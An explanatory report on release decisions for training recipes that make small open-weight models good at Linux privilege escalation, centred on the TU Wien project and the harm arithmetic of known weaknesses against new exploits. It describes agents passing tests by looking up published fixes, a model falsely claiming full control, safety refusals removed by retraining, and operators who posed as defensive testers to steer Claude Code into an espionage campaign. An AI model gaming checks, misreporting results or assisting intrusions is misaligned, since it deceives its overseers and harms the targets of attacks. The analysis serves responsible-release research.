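# Deciding Whether to Publish Training Recipes That Make Small Open Models Better at Offensive Security

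## What is a training recipe for offensive security, and what is a release review?

Offensive security is the practice of attacking computer systems to find out how an intruder could get in. Companies hire penetration testers to do this, and criminals do it without permission. Much of the work is repetitive and takes patience. The attacker examines an unfamiliar machine, guesses which of many known weaknesses it has, tries one, reads the result, and tries another. Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for parts of this work.

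A general model small enough to run on a home computer tends to be unreliable at offensive security, but further training can make it more reliable. A *post-training recipe* is the combination of data, training stages and settings that turns a general model into one that is good at a given task. It is called "post-training" because it follows the far more expensive training that taught the model language.

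Researchers usually publish their recipes so that others can check them and build on them, but they have a reason to hesitate when a recipe trains a model to break into computers. A *release review* is a deliberate decision, made by the researchers or by someone else, about which parts of such a project to publish, to whom and when. The idea is older than security agents. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) quotes a Google policy of releasing no research "without first reviewing the potential risks for abuse".

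One recipe that calls for such a decision comes from TU Wien, a university in Vienna. *Post-Training Local LLM Agents for Linux Privilege Escalation with Verifiable Rewards* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) describes training a freely available model with 4 billion parameters for *privilege escalation*, going from an ordinary account to full control of the computer.

### How a general model becomes a security agent

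A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces in response to other text. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and train further. To count as open source, a model's training data and code must also be available. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) notes that most open-weight models don't meet this standard. In this report, a *small model* has roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer and runs on one consumer graphics card.

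A model only produces text, so it cannot operate a computer by itself. To make it an agent, researchers connect it to a machine through ordinary software called an agent program or "harness". The program describes the task to the model, and the model writes a command. The program runs the command and adds the output to the conversation, and the model uses that output to choose its next command. In the Vienna project, the program starts every attempt on a fresh, isolated practice machine and stops when the model has full control or has used up a fixed number of rounds. None of this requires a specially trained model. Happe (2023) had already built such a program, called wintermute, to test how well existing models did at privilege escalation.

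Training proper begins with imitation. A stronger model, the teacher, attempts many practice tasks while software records its commands, the machine's replies and often the teacher's written reasoning. Each record is a *trace*. The researchers discard the failed attempts and train the small model to reproduce the rest. The number of traces can be small. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) used 486 successful traces to train models of three sizes. The traces came from two large open-weight models that solved 274 capture-the-flag puzzles, contest tasks in which a hidden string of text (the flag) proves that the player got in.

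Imitation has limits, because a small model acting alone soon reaches situations that its teacher never encountered. The next stage is therefore reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly, software checks whether each attempt worked, and training makes the choices behind successful attempts more likely. A training signal that comes from an automatic check rather than a human grader is called a *verifiable reward*.

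A model that practised on only a few fixed machines could memorise their passwords and file locations. An *environment generator* is software that produces many fresh practice systems, each with a planted weakness and different incidental details. The Vienna team wrote generators for ten families of weakness. For the final test, it used a *bounded benchmark*, a fixed and isolated set of tasks with a limit on the number of steps. It took the 12 tasks from Happe's earlier work and kept them out of the training.

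Security tasks of this sort suit the method because software can quickly check whether the agent has full control of the machine. Training a model to write better essays, by contrast, requires collecting human judgments, which is slow and leaves room for disagreement about what a good essay is. Normann and colleagues chose privilege escalation largely because success is easy to check, and also because a practice machine resets reliably between attempts.

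The arrangement depends on the check being sound, since training reinforces whatever passes it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes coding agents that passed their tests by looking up the published fix for a bug they were meant to repair themselves. The Vienna check guards against one version of this by requiring evidence that the model can get only by taking full control, so a false claim of success earns no reward. The Xiaomi report also shows that this kind of training happens outside specialist security groups, since cyber security made up 4% of MiMo-V2.6's training tasks.

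### Known weaknesses and new attacks

Skill at breaking into computers is *dual use* because defenders can use it to find the holes in a network and intruders can use it to get through them. The finished agent is dual use, and so is most of what went into it. Normann and colleagues acknowledge the risk, and part of their answer depends on two technical terms.

A *documented weakness* is a flaw or misconfiguration that someone has already described publicly. Many of these weaknesses allow privilege escalation on Linux, and universities teach them. *Privilege Escalation* (Ostermayer, Possegger and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides for a course at Graz University of Technology, covers common weaknesses in Unix systems and then invites students to try for themselves. A misconfiguration can be described in textbooks and still be present on a particular company's server.

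An *exploit primitive* is a basic technique that turns a weakness into some control over a system, such as a way to make a program overwrite memory it should not change. Attackers build complete attacks from primitives, so a new one gives them a new capability. The Vienna project produced a model that uses existing primitives more reliably. It used only documented weaknesses and introduced no new primitives.

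This matters for a release review because computer security already has a routine for new weaknesses. The finder privately tells the software's maker, the maker prepares a fix, and publication follows. A recipe for using old weaknesses well does not fit this routine because there is no maker to notify and no fix to wait for, so its developers need another basis for deciding whether to publish.

### What each artifact lets a recipient do

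An *artifact* is anything that researchers release with a paper or as part of it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examines what access to each component of an AI model would allow a person to do. A security recipe has seven main artifacts, which differ a good deal in what they would allow a person to do.

| Artifact | Check the result | Repeat the training | Apply the recipe to a newer base model | Run the finished agent at once |
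|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Only by judging the method and the argument | Slowly, after rebuilding everything else | Slowly, for the same reason | No |
| Benchmark | Yes, given the weights and the agent program | No, but it measures whether a repeat worked | No, but it measures the new model | No |
| Agent program | Needed for a like-for-like test | Needed for the practice stage | Yes, it can drive other models | Only together with the weights; otherwise it runs an untrained model |
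| Traces | Partly: they reveal what the model imitated | Yes, the imitation stage | Yes, the imitation stage | No |
| Environment generator | Yes, on fresh tasks | Yes, the practice stage, and it allows new traces | Yes, with a renewable supply of tasks | No |
| Training code | Partly: it reveals exactly what the authors did | Yes, given traces and generator | Yes, given traces and generator | No |
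| Weights | Yes, given the benchmark and the agent program | No | No, they belong to one base model | Yes, given an agent program |

The weights are the only artifact that gives a recipient the finished skill. Anyone who can run the model can use it, without training hardware or knowledge of machine learning. But the weights stay only as capable as they were on the day of release, while the traces, the generator and the training code can be reused on better base models that come out later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that weights alone do not let anyone reproduce the training. Publishing the weights but not the generator is a very different choice from doing the reverse, even though teams may describe either as "open".

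The difference is partly in who benefits. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) distinguishes three hazards in published research. A "product hazard" is software that people can use directly for harm, and it mostly helps those with little skill or only a weak motive. A "data hazard" is detailed information or material that helps people with some technical ability but no research team. An "attention hazard" only alerts people that something is possible. Weights bundled with an agent program are close to a product hazard. Traces, the generator and training code are closer to a data hazard, and the paper published alone is mainly an attention hazard.

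These categories are not fully separate. In *CTF-Dojo*, a few hundred traces were enough for the imitation stage on several models, so a team that releases its traces has released much of the recipe, whether or not it publishes the training code. Withholding the practice machines doesn't prevent others from getting traces either. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) describes a way to synthesise them without a real machine, by having language models play the target's side of the exchange.

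*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sorts what developers release into the model itself, components for analysing its risks, and components for replicating it, and notes that the groups overlap. In a security recipe they overlap almost completely, which makes most release decisions in this field hard. For example, a reader who suspects that test tasks slipped into the training data and inflated the score has to inspect the generator and the traces to find out, and these are exactly what somebody would want in order to train another such agent.

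### Why nobody can take a release back

A company that serves a model over the internet can undo a release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing that model, existing copies would still work.

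Removal from the big hosting sites is a real barrier for casual misusers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), though a motivated person can still find a stored or rehosted copy. Tse and colleagues describe open-weight release as one-directional because a developer can release a closed model at any time but can never withdraw it afterwards. They also argue that misuse of the largest open models will be concentrated among well-resourced groups, since running and retraining those models takes serious hardware. That argument does not apply to small models. In an early version of the Vienna work, the trained addition to the base model was a 68-megabyte file.

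The same is true of the other artifacts. Traces and code are easy to copy, and people would still know the method even if every file disappeared. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an "access ratchet", because access to a technology generally only increases.

Developers train general models to refuse harmful requests, but those refusals cannot be relied on once the weights are published. Some of the protection around a commercial chatbot is outside the model, in filters, usage limits and account monitoring, and none of it applies when people run the model on their own machines. The refusals trained into the weights can be removed with a little more training. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have already been retrained specifically to disable safeguards, and they judge that the most a developer can hope for is to make the retraining laborious. Thinking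 Machines, a company with an interest in open release, reaches the same view in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It retrained its own Inkling models to comply with harmful requests before publishing them because it did not consider refusal a durable safeguard.

Refusals matter little for a security recipe. A model trained to take over machines is supposed to comply when asked to do so. Refusals are also a property of one set of weights, so they don't restrain someone who uses the recipe to train a new set.

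### Four separate choices

Release involves several decisions, though people often argue about it as if it were one. Ovadya and Whittlestone, writing about faked audio and video, divided it into content, timing and distribution, and pointed out that choosing what to research comes before all three. A security recipe involves the same four choices.

The earliest choice is what to build, and a review that starts when the paper is ready comes too late to affect it. A team can confine itself to documented weaknesses, to isolated practice machines, or to a single narrow task. A limit at this stage holds better than any later one because an artifact that was never made can't leak. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing risk at the beginning of a project, as ethics boards do for medical studies, but they admit that this is difficult in AI, where much research produces general abilities with many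 uses.

The reviewer next considers what to publish, which can range from a description of the idea to a complete running system. This requires looking at what is already public, because two pieces of research that seem harmless separately can be dangerous together. The common measure is *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as one possible approach that is hard to apply in practice. It also warns that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk but together increase it greatly.

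Who receives an artifact is also a separate decision. A team can release it to everyone or use *gated access*, giving it only to people the team has approved. Two teams might publish the same paper and make opposite decisions about who gets the weights.

The last question is when to publish. A team can publish immediately, or wait for a fixed date or an event, such as another group publishing the same method. In a *staged release*, the team publishes the artifacts in steps, leaving time between them to observe what happens or to prepare defences. Thinking Machines sketches one path for models, from monitored access for a limited group to downloadable weights, with each step depending on what the previous one revealed. A team that starts with a narrow release can still decide later what else to publish, to whom and when, which it can't do after publishing everything on the first day.

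## What did the Vienna privilege-escalation project release, and what do its safeguards limit?

The team at TU Wien has published almost everything it made: the paper, the code, the datasets, the trained models and records of the test runs. It released them in three steps over eight months, and what it said about releasing them changed each time.

### Three versions of one paper

In the first version of the paper, published on 19 March 2026, Normann and colleagues wrote that they planned to release the artifacts other researchers would need to build on their work, "subject to dual-use review", but named no reviewer or criteria. In a second version, online by July, the team reported releasing its code, datasets and models. The current version, from 18 November, has a new title, *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, and its list of released artifacts also includes the evaluation traces,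 which record the models' attempts on the test machines. The team says it published the material so that outsiders can verify the results and use it for defensive research.

The ethics section of the current version does not describe the promised dual-use review. It explains that two other kinds of oversight did not apply, because the project had no human subjects for a university ethics board to consider and no new flaw to report to a software maker. The dual-use review was therefore the only announced step at which someone would have asked what strangers might do with the model.

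The team may well have weighed other release options, perhaps in a meeting, and may have recorded the result in a repository or model card. But the ethics section doesn't show whether anyone considered, for example, publishing the traces and withholding the weights. This omission matters even if the release was right, because the next team with a similar model can copy the decision without seeing the reasoning behind it.

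The team chose to release the ready-to-use weights as well as the reusable code and training data. It didn't have to decide whether to release the benchmark, because members of the group had published it years earlier.

The evaluation traces are probably the easiest part of the release to defend, because they let a sceptic check a claimed success command by command without running anything. Their drawback for research is that they contain worked solutions to the test machines. A later model trained on them could score well on those machines and still be poor at everything else.

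### What the trained model can do

The 12 test machines come from a benchmark that Happe, Kaplan and Cito introduced in *LLMs as Hackers* (2023). Each machine has one planted weakness, and the agent starts with an ordinary user account. On three machines, a program runs with more rights than it should. Six have passwords or keys that are weak, reused or left in a readable place. Two have scheduled tasks that an ordinary user can tamper with. On the last, the user belongs to a group that controls Docker, a program for running isolated containers.

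Normann and colleagues ran each model ten times on each of the 12 machines, or 120 runs per model, and counted the runs that ended in full control within 20 rounds. The base model, Qwen3 4B, succeeded in 40.8% of runs. Training it to imitate a stronger model's traces raised this to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 93.3%. The final model succeeded within five rounds in 78.3% of runs. In the earlier work, a professional penetration tester solved 75% of the same machines without hints, and older automatic tools solved between one and three of the 12.

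The team puts the cost of the training run at about $121 at European rental prices, down from $269 in the March version. The reinforcement learning stage took four data-centre processors about eleven and a half hours, and the team notes that only the finished model fits on home hardware. The $121 excludes the months of work on the generators and the training set-up, but anyone who downloads the code gets that work for free.

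A less prominent test, of how much the models depend on detailed instructions, may matter more for a release decision than the headline result. The team reran the benchmark with three sets of instructions, from detailed to minimal. The base model's success rate fell from 42.1% with detailed instructions to 21.7% with minimal ones, while the trained model's stayed between 88.3% and 91.7%. That range is slightly below the headline figure, which gives an idea of how much these numbers vary between reruns. An operator therefore needs much less skill in instructing the trained model, which moves its weights closer to what Ovadya and Whittlestone call a "product hazard".

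There is also some evidence that the released artifacts are more useful than the written description. Normann and colleagues warn that some reasonable changes to the reward can eliminate the gains from this kind of training, so anyone who changes it has to test again. A reader with only the paper would run into that problem, whereas the released code provides a working configuration to start from.

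### Containers and step limits

Normann and colleagues write that "the dual-use risk is real" and describe three precautions they took. They used only documented weaknesses, ran all experiments in isolated containers, and tested the model on a bounded benchmark instead of having it carry out open-ended attacks.

In a project like this, something can go wrong in the laboratory while an agent is issuing commands, and somebody can misuse the model after downloading it. A safeguard against laboratory accidents may do nothing to prevent that misuse.

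Isolated containers limit the damage a language model can do by accident during the experiments. In the 2023 experiments, a locally run model issued a command that deletes most of the programs on a Linux system. In a disposable container, that ruins one run, but it would do much more harm on a university server. An agent that reached the network could also attack machines whose owners never agreed to take part. Normann and colleagues add in the current version that their experiments touched no live systems belonging to others.

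This protection doesn't come with the weights, because whoever runs the model chooses which machine to connect it to. The containers were part of how the team did its research responsibly, but they have no bearing on whether to publish the result.

The benchmark's limit on rounds keeps the experiment affordable and makes models comparable, and its fixed tasks mean that the team never ran the model against an open-ended target. But the limit is a setting in the agent program that anyone running the program can change. Nothing built into the model makes it stop after 20 rounds or work only on machines that resemble the 12.

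A bounded benchmark makes the experiment safer, but researchers who test a model only on a small set of artificial machines cannot tell how it would do on real ones, which is roughly what a reviewer needs to know before release. Testing on strangers' servers would be worse, but there are many options in between, such as a purpose-built office network with working defences.

### What the twelve machines leave out

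The benchmark's most important omission is well-maintained computers. Every machine in it has an exploitable weakness of the kind an administrator removes when hardening a server. The 93.3% is therefore the chance of success when one of a dozen textbook mistakes is present. Estimating the chance of taking over a randomly chosen server would also require knowing how common those mistakes are.

Nobody monitors the test machines either, and accounts don't lock after too many wrong password guesses. In the March version, the one failed run on the Docker machine consisted largely of repeated guesses. These only used up rounds in the benchmark, but on a monitored server they could well have set off an alarm before the model made any progress.

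In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) use the same benchmark and explain that it assumes the attacker already has a working login, perhaps from a phishing email or an earlier breach. Getting that login is out of scope, and so is moving to other computers afterwards. Even a model that escalates privileges perfectly would still need somebody or something to carry out the other steps of an intrusion.

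These gaps all suggest that the score overstates the danger, but some others suggest that it understates it. A real intruder has no 20-round limit and can try again after a failed run. The intruder can also step in when the model gets stuck, which the benchmark doesn't measure because its runs are unaided. Probst and colleagues found that a little help makes a large difference to small models.

The scenarios are also less varied than real systems. Normann and colleagues acknowledge that their generators cover common families of misconfiguration "but not the long tail of real-world escalation paths". A real machine may have an unusual combination of software that no generator produces, or three partial weaknesses and no complete one.

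Prior exposure to the benchmark may also have affected the results. Probst and colleagues point out that the benchmark is older than the models they tested, so its contents could have been in the models' original training data. Normann and colleagues kept the benchmark's passwords, file names and other specific values out of their own training, but they couldn't control what Qwen3's makers had already trained it on. The effect is probably small, because the untrained models would do better than they do if having read about the machines were enough.

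The benchmark is good evidence that the recipe works, but the omissions make it rather poor evidence about harm. It can't show whether the released model is dangerous in practice, though people sometimes read "we tested only within a bounded benchmark" as evidence that it is harmless.

### Does restricting the scenarios restrict the model?

The remaining safeguard is the restriction to documented weaknesses. Unlike the containers, it affects what the public receives, since the training teaches the model no secret technique. The Vienna experiments can show whether a model that practised on a restricted list of weaknesses stays limited to that list, but not whether the release is less dangerous than a new exploit.

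As a test, the team left one family, the Docker weakness, out of training. The trained model took over that machine in 2 of 10 runs, and it took over the other 11 machines in all 110 runs. Those 11 machines were new instances with details the model had not practised on, so it had learned to handle the families and had not just memorised particular machines.

The model averaged 93.3%, and all eight of its failures came from the one weakness that the team had withheld from training. It became extremely reliable on the weaknesses it had practised but stayed poor at that one. This result supports the argument that restricting the training scenarios restricts the model.

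The March version's results suggest the opposite, however. The team had withheld the same weakness from training. After training on other weaknesses, the model solved it in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for the untrained base model and 6 of 10 for the model after imitation. Normann and colleagues called the result notable at the time and suggested that training had drawn out knowledge the base model already had.

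The different round limits don't explain the gap. The per-machine scores in March allowed 60 rounds rather than 20, and the model succeeded in 115 of 120 runs. Its success rate at 20 rounds was 95.8%, which is also 115 of 120, so every success, including all nine on the Docker machine, came within the first 20 rounds. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap. Ten runs is a small sample, but if the two models were equally good at this task, a gap as wide as nine against two would occur less than once in a hundred comparisons.

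The remaining possible explanation is the training. The team retrained the model between versions, using less than half the computing time, and more than one thing changed, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause. It does show that two models from the same team, both built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and both trained without the same weakness, ended up with very different abilities on it. Nobody could have predicted which model would do better from the list of training scenarios alone.

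In the current version, Normann and colleagues attribute the poor result to the base model. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour that a model already shows occasionally, so there is little to strengthen if the original training data contained little about a particular chain of steps and practice contained nothing. They note that Gemma 4 31B, a Google model nearly eight times the size, solved the Docker machine in 10 of 10 runs without this training. They rightly caution that this doesn't prove the recipe would work on a larger model, since they didn't try it on one.

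If the explanation is right, the released model is limited largely by what a 4-billion-parameter model happens to know. That is a weak safeguard, because the team did not design it and it may not hold for another base model. The test results also hint that it is weak. The classification of the test machines has one label for the machine whose weakness was withheld on purpose and another for machines whose weakness has no direct counterpart in the generators. The model solved all 11 machines other than the withheld one every time, including any with the second label.

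One withheld family, ten runs per version and a single base model are too little evidence to show whether scenario restriction works. A reviewer who planned to rely on it would want to see results for each of several withheld families before the weights were released.

The recipe is even less restricted than the model, because the scenario restriction applies to the data, which others can replace. Normann and colleagues call any task a plausible candidate for their method if software can check the outcome and the model can act through tools. They mention reproducing crashes and validating patches, both of which are useful to defenders. The ethics section relies on the scenarios being narrow, while the discussion section presents the method's breadth as the main contribution. There is some tension between these claims, but both can be accurate because they describe different artifacts, both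 of which the team released.

### An earlier reason that expired

Part of the same group had faced a release decision before. Happe, Kaplan and Cito wrote hackingBuddyGPT, an agent program for Linux privilege escalation. In October 2023 they published the program, the benchmark and their test logs, and explained why in a short ethics passage.

The Vienna researchers argued that the threat could no longer be contained because criminals were already using language models. They said defenders could only gain from knowing what the models can and can't do, and could use the logs to tell an automated attacker from a human one. They also assessed the models that people might connect to the program. Models that run locally, with no company filtering the requests, were "not sophisticated enough" for privilege escalation yet. GPT-4, which OpenAI serves over the internet, seemed capable, but it was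 expensive and had filters, although people could get around them.

The assessment of local models was accurate for 2023. The group had tried several 70-billion-parameter models based on Meta's Llama 2, but left them out of the main comparison because they performed so badly. The models produced muddled commands, and one model's output falsely stated that it had taken full control.

The argument that criminals already had AI tools was weaker than it sounds, because its evidence was a handful of products, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, that sellers advertised for writing phishing messages and malicious code. Happe and colleagues noted that they could not verify the advertisements, and they added in the later journal version that they knew of no such product that attacked systems autonomously. Evidence that criminals had AI help with phishing messages does not show that an autonomous attack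 program would give them nothing new.

The argument therefore depended in good part on the remark about local models, which was qualified with "yet". Within two years, work from the same university began to show that the remark no longer held. A diploma thesis at TU Wien, *Enhancing Linux privilege escalation attack capabilities of local LLM agents* (Probst, 2025), added five components to the group's earlier program to help a weak model reason and keep track of what it has seen. With these components and a hint about where to look, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters reached 67% on the benchmark. Probst and colleagues later published the work as a paper and concluded that local models are viable for autonomous privilege escalation.

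| Date | Work | Local model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Happe and colleagues | Llama 2 variants, 70 billion parameters | Too weak for the main comparison |
| Journal version, accepted October 2025 | Happe and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion | 0 of 12 machines; 2 of 12 with hints |
| 2025 | Probst | Llama 3.1, 8 billion, and Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 67% with hints and added components |
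| March 2026 | Normann and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion, after post-training | 95.8% of runs |
| November 2026 | Normann and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion, retrained | 93.3% of runs |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Probst and colleagues counted a machine as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts, while Normann and colleagues counted every run separately, which is stricter. The 67% also depended heavily on the hints. With the added components alone, the two small models rose only from 8% to 17%, because they rarely found the weakness without being pointed towards it. The March 2026 result showed that, on this benchmark, a local model half the size was good enough on its own, which a defender of the original statement could still have disputed in 2025.

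The filters that Happe and colleagues had mentioned mattered little for local models. Of the local models that Probst and colleagues tested, only Llama 3.1 8B refused any requests. They switched to a publicly downloadable version from which someone else had already removed the refusals.

The sentence is still in the journal version of the 2023 paper, accepted on 20 October 2025, although the experiments behind it now use Llama 3 instead of Llama 2. In April 2026, hackingBuddyGPT's *Ethics* page also still listed it as a reason for making the tool public, even though the group's members had disproved it a month earlier by reporting 95.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model. There is no reason to suspect bad faith, since people write an ethics passage once, at the end of a project, and then copy it along with the rest of the text.

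The original paper cited the weakness of local models as a reassurance, a few paragraphs after it recommended work on improving them. That reassurance was temporary, while the release was permanent. This is especially a problem for an agent program, because it works with whatever model the user connects to it. A copy downloaded in 2023 became more capable each time a company published a better open-weight model, without any further decision in Vienna. The project also grew, since Probst and colleagues contributed their extensions back to the public version.

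The benefit to defenders can also become outdated. Happe and colleagues hoped their logs would help people recognise an automated attacker, and they described telltale habits such as repeating nearly the same command. Probst and colleagues saw the same habit in small models and proposed planting decoys to waste an attacker's time. A model that usually finishes within five rounds has much less opportunity to repeat itself. GPT-4 logs from 2023 may therefore be of little help in recognising a trained small model on a server, which is one argument for the new evaluation traces Normann and colleagues released.

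A team can't recall a tool once its reason for releasing it no longer holds, but it can reconsider before releasing an extension or a new set of weights. Probst and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that stronger local models could lower the barrier to misuse, and they published their code and data anyway because they considered the knowledge essential for defenders. That argument at least fits the results. A team that relies on the weakness of current models to justify a release could write down which result would change its mind and who will check for it. In this case, a score on the group's own benchmark could have served as that result.

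Normann and colleagues could not have reused the 2023 argument, because their paper's main claim is that a small local model can now do the task. They instead justify release on the grounds that the weaknesses are already public. New models will not change that, so this argument should hold for longer than the 2023 one. How reassuring it is depends on what had been keeping people from exploiting those weaknesses.

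## Is better use of known weaknesses less dangerous than a new exploit?

Like the Vienna group, most researchers who build offensive agents have a tool that attacks well but no new flaw to report. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers that introduced such agents between 2023 and 2026. (Happe and Cito also co-wrote the Vienna paper.) Only one of the 54 reported a previously unknown vulnerability, and the rest mostly "industrialize existing attacks".

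The argument for publishing such work is that it teaches attackers no new way into a computer, so an administrator who followed standard security advice is as safe as before. A new exploit, by contrast, works even against people who followed that advice.

The reply is that exploiting a known weakness still requires someone to do patient trial and error on every machine. De Gregorio argues that open-weight models lower the barriers of expertise, resources and time, so people with basic technical knowledge could carry out attacks otherwise beyond them.

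Normann and colleagues in Vienna estimate that their trained model costs about a fifth of a cent in computing per successful escalation. The professional tester who tried the same benchmark took roughly five minutes per machine. At $30 an hour, that time would cost $2.50, more than a thousand times as much.

### A simple product

The disagreement becomes clearer as arithmetic. If each attacked system gets one attempt, the number of break-ins in a month is

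*systems with the weakness × share attacked × success per attempt*

Publishing a new exploit increases the number of systems that people know how to attack. That number falls again as owners install the software maker's patch. Publishing a better agent doesn't change the number, but it makes each attempt more likely to succeed. It can also increase the share of vulnerable systems that are attacked, because each attempt takes less money and attention. Both effects last as long as the weaknesses remain.

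All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher publishes an exploit for a program that runs on 200,000 servers. Attackers try 5% of the vulnerable servers each month and half of the attempts work, causing 5,000 break-ins in the first month. A patch comes out at once and the number of unpatched servers halves every month, so the total number of break-ins levels off at about 10,000.

Another researcher publishes an agent that exploits textbook mistakes, which are present on 100,000 servers. Attackers were already trying 1% of these servers each month and succeeding 40% of the time, which led to 400 break-ins a month. The agent doubles both rates, to 2% and 80%, so break-ins quadruple to 1,600 a month, 1,200 more than before. Administrators fix some mistakes and make new ones, so the number of weak servers stays the same.

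| Time since release | Total break-ins from the new exploit | Total extra break-ins from the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5,000 | 1,200 |
| 3 months | 8,750 | 3,600 |
| 6 months | 9,844 | 7,200 |
| 9 months | 9,980 | 10,800 |
| 12 months | 9,998 | 14,400 |

The exploit does much more harm at first, but the agent's total harm overtakes it in the ninth month. Other invented numbers could reverse this result. If administrators removed 20% of the textbook mistakes every month and made no new ones, the agent would add only 6,000 break-ins in total. At any removal rate above 12% a month, the agent would never catch up with the exploit. A smaller improvement would also delay the agent. If it raised success from 40% to 50% without leading anyone to attack more, it would add 100 break-ins a month and take more than eight years to catch up.

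The claim that a paper reveals nothing new therefore concerns only the number of weak systems, and it can be true even if the other two factors rise.

The product also has no term for defenders who use the same agent to find and correct their own mistakes, and it treats all break-ins as equally harmful. Treating them equally probably understates the harm of new exploits, since their users tend to choose valuable targets. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, review the *zero-days* of 2025, which they define as flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. Where they could tell who was responsible, spyware companies and their customers accounted for the most, followed by state espionage groups. They linked only nine of the year's 90 zero-days to groups that were after money. A published paper that included a working zero-day would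 give ordinary criminals something few of them have.

### How intrusions begin

Nobody has measured the three factors for the world's computers, but several organisations count how intruders get in. Their figures give some idea of how much harm comes from old weaknesses and how much from new ones.

The broadest count is Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report*. Its 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026) and draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries (Security Point Break, 2026). In 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier, the intruder first got in by exploiting a software vulnerability. Exploitation was the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. Abuse of stolen credentials fell to 13%, partly because Verizon now counts pretexting (tricking somebody with a false story) separately.

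Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, counts only intrusions that it investigated itself. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that exploits were the entry route in 32% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, voice phishing in 11%, an earlier compromise by someone else in 10% and email phishing in 6%. These percentages cover only cases in which Mandiant could identify the route, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. SecurityWeek reports that voice phishing was the most common route into cloud services, at 23%, while stolen credentials accounted for 16% and exploits for only 6%.

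In these headline figures, a break-in counts as exploitation whether the flaw had been public for five years or was still secret. The figures also don't include a separate share for misconfigurations, which are most of what the Vienna model exploits.

Two other counts help a little, though they measure flaws rather than break-ins. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, including only those that someone detected and disclosed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, before or after a patch. It added 245 in 2025, for a total of 1,484, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), it had added another 324 by 27 November 2026, which is about a third more than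 in all of 2025.

The counts of 90 and 245 come from lists with different criteria, so dividing them does not show that over a third of exploited flaws are zero-days. A count of flaws is also a poor measure of the number of victims. In one 2025 campaign that Charrier and colleagues describe, extortionists used one or two flaws in Oracle's business software to break into many companies, starting weeks before a patch existed. In the product, this corresponds to a sudden rise in the number of weak systems.

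There is good evidence that known flaws stay unfixed for a long time. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue during 2025, according to Verizon figures in eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days. Verizon's researchers blame the growth in exploitation more on this backlog than on AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

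One Mandiant figure, however, is a reason not to dismiss new exploits as a minor part of the problem. Kutscher puts the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at an estimated minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch. A few flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months could lower the mean a lot, though, and the figure doesn't measure how many people fell victim before and after the patch.

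No comparable measure shows how long textbook misconfigurations persist. CISA's catalogue doesn't list a reused password or a careless permission on one company's server. Yet how quickly administrators correct such mistakes determines the winner in the invented example.

### An espionage campaign with ordinary tools

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented case of AI improving the use of known techniques. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

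The operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to software that split an attack into small tasks, and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation. In one sequence, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

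Anthropic found that the group relied "overwhelmingly on open source penetration testing tools", such as network scanners and password crackers, and wrote little malware of its own. Its custom software mainly connected these tools to the model. Anthropic concluded that offensive capability increasingly comes from coordinating common resources rather than from technical innovation, which almost directly contradicts the "nothing new" argument.

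In the same sequence, however, the model also found a flaw on the target's systems and wrote a custom payload for it. The flaw was of a well-known type, in which the attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf, but this instance may have been previously unknown. An agent that is good at known types of weakness can find new instances of them, so the line between using old flaws and finding new ones is less firm than release statements suggest.

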